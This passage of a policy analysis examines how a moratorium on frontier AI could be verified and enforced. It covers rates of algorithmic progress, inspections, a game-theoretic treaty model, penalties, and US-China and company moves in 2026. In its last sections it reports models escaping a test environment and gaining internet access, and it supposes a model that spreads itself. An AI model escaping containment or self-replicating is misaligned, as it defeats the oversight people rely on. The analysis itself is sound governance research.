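Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of ability. They used three families of Llama models, whose members differ mainly in size, to work out how much ability extra compute buys. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Frontier models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, which gives

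g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the choice of family, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of about 1.6 times a year, or 2.2 with better data, in a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest figure, 60, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use 3 in their draft treaty.

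| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years | What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 1.6 | 10 | 10²⁵ |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 243 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | about 7,800 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 100,000 | 10²⁹ |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 | about 780 million | 7.8 × 10³² |

If training methods became 3 times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to about half of a 5 × 10²⁶ run with today's methods. At 6 times a year, it would be equivalent to more than fifteen such runs. Nobody knows whether the faster rates could last that long. Small models catch up partly by training on the answers of larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that this reproduces existing abilities with less compute but doesn't produce higher ones. If the best models stopped improving, this source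 of progress would eventually run out.

The members could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but if it had to fall by a factor of three each year, it would be down to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. The draft would let anyone own 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site, and by its own estimate of their speed, those chips would perform that many operations in about three days.

### Why progress might slow under a cap

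All these rates come from years in which developers were also using far more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that most of them saved little. The great exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, their results account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributed 352 of this and a better balance between model size and data another 3.7, which leaves little for everything else:

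3,360 ÷ (352 × 3.7) ≈ 2.6

Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from two old ideas that helped more as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have looked much smaller if compute had stayed the same, as it would under a cap. But the experiments did not test better data, and they stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI observes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

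Researchers also need compute to find algorithmic improvements. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team with only eight H100s could have developed about half of them, and nine needed almost no computation. He concludes that a compute cap alone is unlikely to slow such work dramatically. But he counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each improvement, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at full size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances did need a great deal of compute to develop and confirm. Economic models have not settled how far research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that it can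 do so readily in one model, but hardly at all in another that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

A cap would probably slow research without stopping it. If progress fell to 1.6 times a year, the members could offset five years of it by cutting the cap to a tenth of its original level. If progress were 3 times a year or more, they would need to restrict the research itself.

### Checks on people

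*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions but does not specify what research to forbid. It covers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known AI company, and academics working on their own.

For detecting secret projects, he trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most. An American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also offer asylum to informants and their families, and cancel any employment contract that forbids reporting. A tip can expose a project that satellite images would not reveal, but the members of a small, committed team may never report it. Whistleblowing intrudes little on other people's privacy, while intelligence agencies may have to read private messages and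 bank records to find unusual hiring or chip rentals.

Inspectors could also interview researchers who used to do work that is now forbidden, or who now do similar work, with an official from their own country watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A government that recruited several of the best for a secret project would have trouble explaining where they had gone. Interviews would miss unknown talent and good liars, and the lie detectors that Scher suggests as a supplement have not been scientifically shown to be reliable. The researchers would have to answer questions about their jobs and ideas for years because of what they know. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI, so extending the interviews far beyond the leading companies would amount to mass surveillance.

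Searches of homes, offices and computers could turn up notes and code, since most researchers keep records. They are the most intrusive check on this list, and Scher suggests that an international judge approve each one. The MIRI draft requires consensus of the executive council for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The United States and China would both be on the council, so each could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

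### Checks on laboratories and publications

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models, so they would still have the staff and equipment for forbidden work. Scher proposes that AI software read all their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations. The software could catch a new training method without showing the rest to a human inspector. It would miss work on computers it didn't monitor, and a clever programmer might disguise code or manipulate the software.

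Resident auditors could notice what the software missed. American regulators have kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would learn trade secrets, and their presence might discourage frank discussion. Monitoring software on work computers, or secure offices where staff leave their phones outside, would make evasion harder still, but would put scientists under conditions that now apply mainly to people with security clearances. A much cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way, though a determined violator could find five who were willing to lie.

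Researchers in sensitive fields might also have to register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. This would catch people who break the rules by accident and make it harder for others to claim they did, but it would miss anyone who didn't report their work. It would also greatly restrict academic freedom, because computer scientists often share their code as they work, and a reviewer would have to guess where an unfinished idea might lead. American law already makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, whoever comes up with them. It remains unclear whether the constitution allows this, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works.

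Many people would obey a ban without close supervision. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A voluntary pause would not reliably get the same compliance, as scientists' own moratoria showed where money was at stake.

### Checks on experiments, data and inference

The remaining checks apply to chips that inspectors already monitor:

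| Check | What it could detect | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of training code | New methods in approved training runs | Training on hidden chips | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Review of training data | Forbidden data, such as too much AI-written text | Well-disguised AI-written text | Exposure of personal or confidential data |
| Monitoring of power and memory use | Work that resembles a forbidden experiment | Experiments that resemble permitted work | False alarms for honest researchers |
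| Screening of inference content | Questions and answers about forbidden research | Disguised requests | Surveillance of users' conversations |
| Approved models only | Models that nobody has cleared | Forbidden uses of a cleared model | Academics need permission to run their own models |

Scher considers the review of training code especially valuable. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips but would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors watch the large clusters. Screening inference would be easy to start, since AI companies already screen conversations for other forbidden uses, but proving to a foreign government that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Inspectors cannot yet reliably confirm which data a developer used. The software locks on films and music, which most closely resemble an approved-models rule, have a poor record.

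### When AI does the research

Automation makes limits on AI research easier to verify when the research runs on monitored chips. An AI system does all its thinking on chips, so inspectors who monitor them can screen every step. They cannot do this with human researchers, who can think about a forbidden problem anywhere. Inspectors can also watch software far more closely than a law could reasonably allow them to watch people.

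Hidden chips make limits on AI research difficult to verify. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, the same hidden chips could do about 243 times as much AI work.

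A project that relies on AI also needs fewer people who might report it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on what L researchers can achieve when AI can do a share α of their tasks, however much computing power they have:

maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. Suppose σ is 0.5. Ten people could then do the work of at most 40 if AI handled half the tasks, and of 1,000 if it handled nine-tenths. Suppose also that each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people a report is almost certain. With ten, the chance is

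1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Human experts were still important in mid-2026. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. In preliminary runs, the agents were better value only for budgets of $3,000 or less. But the agents' role is growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

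Scher would try to stop developers from building models that can do AI research unaided. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of research skill. Such rules would not restrict existing models that can already do this research. Once such a model exists, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the weights, so a moratorium would be much easier to verify if governments agreed on it before then.

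### Which research should stay free

The MIRI draft makes reliable methods for aligning superintelligence a condition for lifting its restrictions, so safety research has to continue. The draft defines restricted research by its likely effect. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that work outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for a single task, would stay legal, as would most studies of how existing models work, searches for dangerous behaviour, and improvements in computer security.

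Safety work that changes how models learn is harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. A regulator could test whether a new method reduces the compute needed for a given ability, but a small test might understate the savings at the cap. The Transformer's advantage, for example, quadrupled when the training run grew thirtyfold.

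An exemption for anyone who claims to be working on safety would be easy to abuse. The closest precedent is the ban on biological weapons, which allows defensive research but gives nobody the right to check what a laboratory counts as defence. It would be better to base the rules on what researchers do. They could examine and test existing models freely, but to experiment with training they would need a licence, use monitored chips, and submit their code and results for review before publishing. The draft could accommodate such licences because it already separates controlled research, which inspectors monitor, from prohibited research. But it would also forbid retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ operations, which could rule out some safety experiments on the largest models. Reviewers would inevitably approve some work that makes AI more capable and reject some that would have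 made it safer, and each wrong rejection could prolong the moratorium.

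## Whether cheating would be caught in time, and what would follow

A government considering cheating may care less about discovery than about what happens afterwards. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the American arms control agency, made this argument in "After Detection—What?" in January 1961. He complained that the debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect violations, although "what counts are the political and military consequences" (reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Forty years later, Roberts (2001) still considered this the fundamental question about compliance in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

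Iklé sorted the possible consequences of a violation in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960). World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, or take military measures to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go further. A violator who expects the gains to outweigh these consequences will go ahead, even if discovery is certain.

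In May 1989, during the START talks, a US government assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Good information about AI chips could still leave the significance of cheating unsettled. Six months of unexplained work by 5,000 chips would be very serious under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but under a cap of 10²⁷ it would be only about 3 per cent of a run at the limit.

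### The choice each government faces

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the third task in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his example, two countries agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. One of them, the follower, is six months behind the other, the leader. Each can keep the agreement or secretly advance, with these payoffs:

| A country's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival advances |
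|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 (cooperate) | 0.6 (wait) |
| Advance | 3.2 (break out) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 unit to each country and control of the technology another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 units and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation and an unopposed breakout are therefore worth

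0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both cooperated.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much countries will pay for

Monitoring gives the injured country a chance to discover the violation and restart its own programme within the response window. Let m be the average number of conclusive findings a month that monitoring would produce against a violator, and w the length of the window in months. The violator escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If it escapes it gets 3.2, and if not it gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and the two race. Cheating stops paying when

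3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

Here a successful breakout beats a race by 2.2, and cooperation beats a race by 1.5. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27m units. A country will join only if cooperation, after this cost, is worth at least as much as racing:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556

The two limits are equal when the window is about 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

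Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. With a 12-month window, the required monitoring would make cheating not worthwhile, but it would expose only about 32 per cent of violators in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, m would have to be ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that thinks one successful breakout could lead to human extinction would want the stricter standard.

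### Why the window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work. In Gan's example, learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first and closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research.

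Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. After two years, a violator would therefore have 16 times the compute it started with and could do research four times as fast, though its best permitted model would be no closer to the leader's.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
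|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months.

These figures assume that the leader restarts as soon as it has proof. If it needs one month to respond, the last date becomes earlier, at month 14.8, and if it needs two, month 10.9. Governments have rarely responded so quickly. Even a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could take more than five weeks from the inspectors' arrival to their final report, and the Executive Council would consider what to do only after that.

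### What would make an agreement last longer

Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end on schedule before a violator could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. This is a strong reason to develop cheap, automatic checks on data centres before negotiations begin.

The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and let inspectors verify it. Cooperation would then be safer, and each country would lose more by ending it. Gan illustrates this by cutting the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth about 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Verifying the safety work would raise monitoring costs, but the agreement would still last longer than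 before if they rose by less than 27 per cent.

Faster growth in compute has the opposite effect. If compute doubled every three months, the last date would be month 10.9. In this model, a pause that stopped production of new training chips would therefore stop the window from shrinking, although better algorithms could still shrink it in the same way.

The example also has an unusually weak follower, whose own research is equivalent to using 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. In a variant where that share is about 7 per cent and the follower learns correspondingly less from the leader, the agreement lasts only until month 8. Epoch AI's count attributed about 5.5 per cent of the world's frontier chips to China, so the main example may overstate how long an agreement would last. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. An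 agreement with that follower could not start unless monitoring became much cheaper.

### Invented payoffs and missing costs

The calculation shows how the time to respond can run out while the visible gap between two countries stays the same. Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last, because the payoffs are invented. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls the other national values illustrative too.

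The model counts monitoring only as a use of resources. It leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control, so real governments might refuse checks that look affordable here. Every finding in the model is also true. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in 36 months would be

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.52

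A leader that restarted at the first alarm would probably end an agreement that nobody had broken, but waiting for confirmation would use up some of its time to respond.

A breakout may also matter less than the payoffs imply, because they are based on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it before then, perhaps in a cyberattack or a war.

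### Restarting development

In the model, the only penalty for cheating is that the injured country restarts its own AI research. This needs no international vote or attack on anyone's territory, and it is unlikely to start a war by itself. But it would end the moratorium, and the race would resume with many more chips than before the pause.

A violator will believe its rival's threat to race only if the rival would rather race than wait. In Gan's main example, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat is credible. Gan also tries a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. There the leader would rather wait than join the race until 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. The agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

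This is a serious problem for the strongest advocates of a moratorium. A government that stopped because it expected superintelligence to kill everyone could hardly threaten to build it in response to a violation. It would need a penalty that hurt the violator without adding to the danger.

### Cutting off chips

Governments would believe a threat to cut off chips, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that an agreement bar, by default, transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to places outside the monitoring system. As a last resort, they would halt production.

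An embargo leaves a violator with the chips it already has. In Gan's model, the follower catches up with the leader in 12 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the start lengthens this only to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at the leading laboratories might therefore gain more time than a chip embargo. An embargo imposed after a violation would presumably gain less than one in place from the start, because the violator could stockpile chips beforehand.

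Embargoes can also lead to war. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan, which depended on American oil for its war in China, attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A country that expected a rival's growing stock of chips to make its own useless might similarly attack early. The danger would be greatest around Taiwan, which China claims and where most advanced chips are made.

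### Shared shutdown keys

Switching off chips the violator already has would be a faster response. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of kill switch. In one possible design, chips work only while they have a valid licence, which both governments must renew with secret digital keys, perhaps every month. If either government refused, the chips would stop working when the licence expired.

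The threat would be credible because it would take little effort to carry out. But each government would be giving its rival the power to shut down hospitals, banks and perhaps military systems that rely on AI. Requiring both governments to approve a shutdown would prevent abuse of that power but let the violator veto its own punishment. A compromise would be to leave essential services on chips without the switch and inspect those chips more closely.

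In a crisis, a sudden shutdown could look like the start of an attack, especially if it affected the armed forces. Slow expiry would give both sides time to talk, but would use up part of the response window. Suspicion is already high. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch. Shutdown keys would also not affect hidden chips from before the agreement, although the violator would still risk losing its declared chips.

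If the chips had no such keys, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored data centre from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because all the chips are in one place. It would work only if the host let the inspectors stay after they found a violation.

### Sanctions

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to join a coalition led by the United States and China because of the two countries' influence, growing awareness of the risks, and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure. They would use sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure only on countries that still refused. The threat is believable against a small economy that depends on trade with both the United States and China, and it carries a fairly low risk of war.

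Sanctions are much weaker against the two leading countries. Each could veto them in the Security Council, and other countries would suffer badly from cutting off trade with either. Sanctions are also slow. The Security Council passed its first nuclear resolution on Iran in 2006, and the deal that limited Iran's programme came nine years later, whereas the longest window in Gan's main example is 12 months. Governments could save some time by agreeing on penalties in advance and applying them automatically unless a large majority voted to stop them.

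### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that governments deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

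A state would begin by spying on the rival project and could then spoil its training runs through hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the project's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The three authors argue that sabotage is relatively easy, so a government would see little point in starting a project that its rivals would wreck. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. The idea is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on a treaty, though it could also support one by serving as the penalty for a breakout.

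Critics think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its project, when the work may look much like ordinary commercial activity. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised such doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs a clearer and earlier limit, because a project could advance too fast to stop once AI was doing the research. An agreed compute cap would provide that limit.

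Sabotage has a mixed record. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, since the victim may mistake it for an equipment fault. Doing it openly would send a clearer warning but put more pressure on the victim to respond.

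A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres, disperse them or put them underground. A moratorium needs governments to declare those sites, and the declaration would also be a list of targets. Defenders of the proposal can reply that rivals already know where the largest data centres are and will consider attacking them in a crisis, with or without written rules. This is probably true, but it makes sabotage a danger that an agreement would have to manage rather than a substitute for one.

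### Military force

Scher and colleagues would let their proposed coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence if other measures failed. Barnett concedes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would weaken deterrence, but adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably also enforce the rules on others. Their fear would therefore make a threat of force more credible, though it would undermine a threat to restart development.

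This reasoning is persuasive if the violator is a small country defying both the United States and China, but much less so if it is one of those two, because an attack on its data centres could lead to nuclear war. A leader would have to accept that immediate danger to prevent an uncertain one, relying on intelligence that might be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003. A violator with nuclear weapons could therefore reasonably expect its rival to hesitate.

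Force also has to come early, because destroying the data centre may not destroy a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett points out that developers normally keep copies of the weights on many chips and save earlier versions throughout training. A developer might also extract the weights from its own secure hardware, which would be easier for it than for a thief. Bombing would then leave fewer chips to run the model, but a copy could survive elsewhere.

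The most extreme case is a model that can spread to new computers without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers responding by disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Either would do enormous harm to people uninvolved in the violation, and he warns that even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

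## Whether the United States, China and the AI companies would agree

Penalties for breaking an agreement matter only if one is reached. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had offered to slow development. Leading American AI companies had asked for slower development and briefly paused some of their own work.

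### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI".

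Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the United States and China would have to tell each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says a channel is needed because, if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents have done elsewhere, neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

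The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials were contacting one another directly. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated over the channel, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange might make AI safer, but it would not commit either country to a slowdown.

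Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden promised that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, and both governments put it in their official summaries, so it is much easier to hold them to than an oral promise about "major" actions.

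### What governments say about a slowdown

Trump has repeatedly rejected the idea. In September, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026, reports the speech at length). But he accepts voluntary safeguards. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a non-binding agreement with AI companies, recommends outside evaluators, much as Amodei had.

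On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the American calls for a slowdown. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). Journalists reasonably read this as a rejection, although Guo did not say that China would refuse every limit. The state newspaper Global Times more bluntly accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

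Amodei had given Beijing grounds for suspicion, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which keep the best chips out of China. That weekend China's minister of state security published an article complaining that some countries use national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (2026).

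Chinese officials do not dismiss the danger. Mint reports that the country's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to watch whether the technology is outrunning people's ability to control it. But Xi's main proposal is wider access to AI. He has offered help to developing countries and suggested an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Open-source models would make a moratorium harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them.

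Other governments are keener on restraint. During the United Nations General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and leaders including Emmanuel Macron of France pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives this account in *Statement*. Finland and Norway can add to the pressure for restraint, but the leading developers are in the United States and China.

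### What the companies have asked for

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter to the American government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by AI Futures Project. The letter therefore sought the means to slow down later, not an immediate halt. Critics called it naive about China and said it was an attempt to write rules that would favour the signatories' employers. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also records the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

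*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting on or before 11 September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with OpenAI's rivals. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and both Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him. According to The Insider, The Washington Post reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would work together to restrain the pace of development.

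By the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted common rules. Amodei said that only a law would make companies comply widely. OpenAI complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposals would slow development at certain points, but neither company asked for a moratorium.

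### What the companies have stopped

OpenAI has paused training twice since the summer, and Anthropic has delayed it once:

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
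| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

Heath (2026) reported the first pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI gave the dates in *Path to Astra* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's delay is also partial, because smaller experiments continue. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei says he will extend the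 delay if the work is unfinished in January.

All three pauses were voluntary. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no competitor had to pause too. Before OpenAI resumed on 1 October, it had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. Later that month two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

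The companies have also promised to let evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. thezvi writes that they have not fully kept this promise, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The American and Chinese governments would have far more to hide from each other than the companies have to hide from evaluators.

Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

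### The American lead and the fear of losing it

Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. In April, Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Neither figure is an independent measurement. If every American developer halted for six weeks and Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, the halt would use up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead by Amodei's estimate and 23 to 46 per cent by Bessent's.

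America's lead in AI makes its government more willing to talk but less willing to stop development. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. A freeze would look worse to Beijing because it would keep China in second place. China refuses a common ceiling on nuclear warheads for a similar reason.

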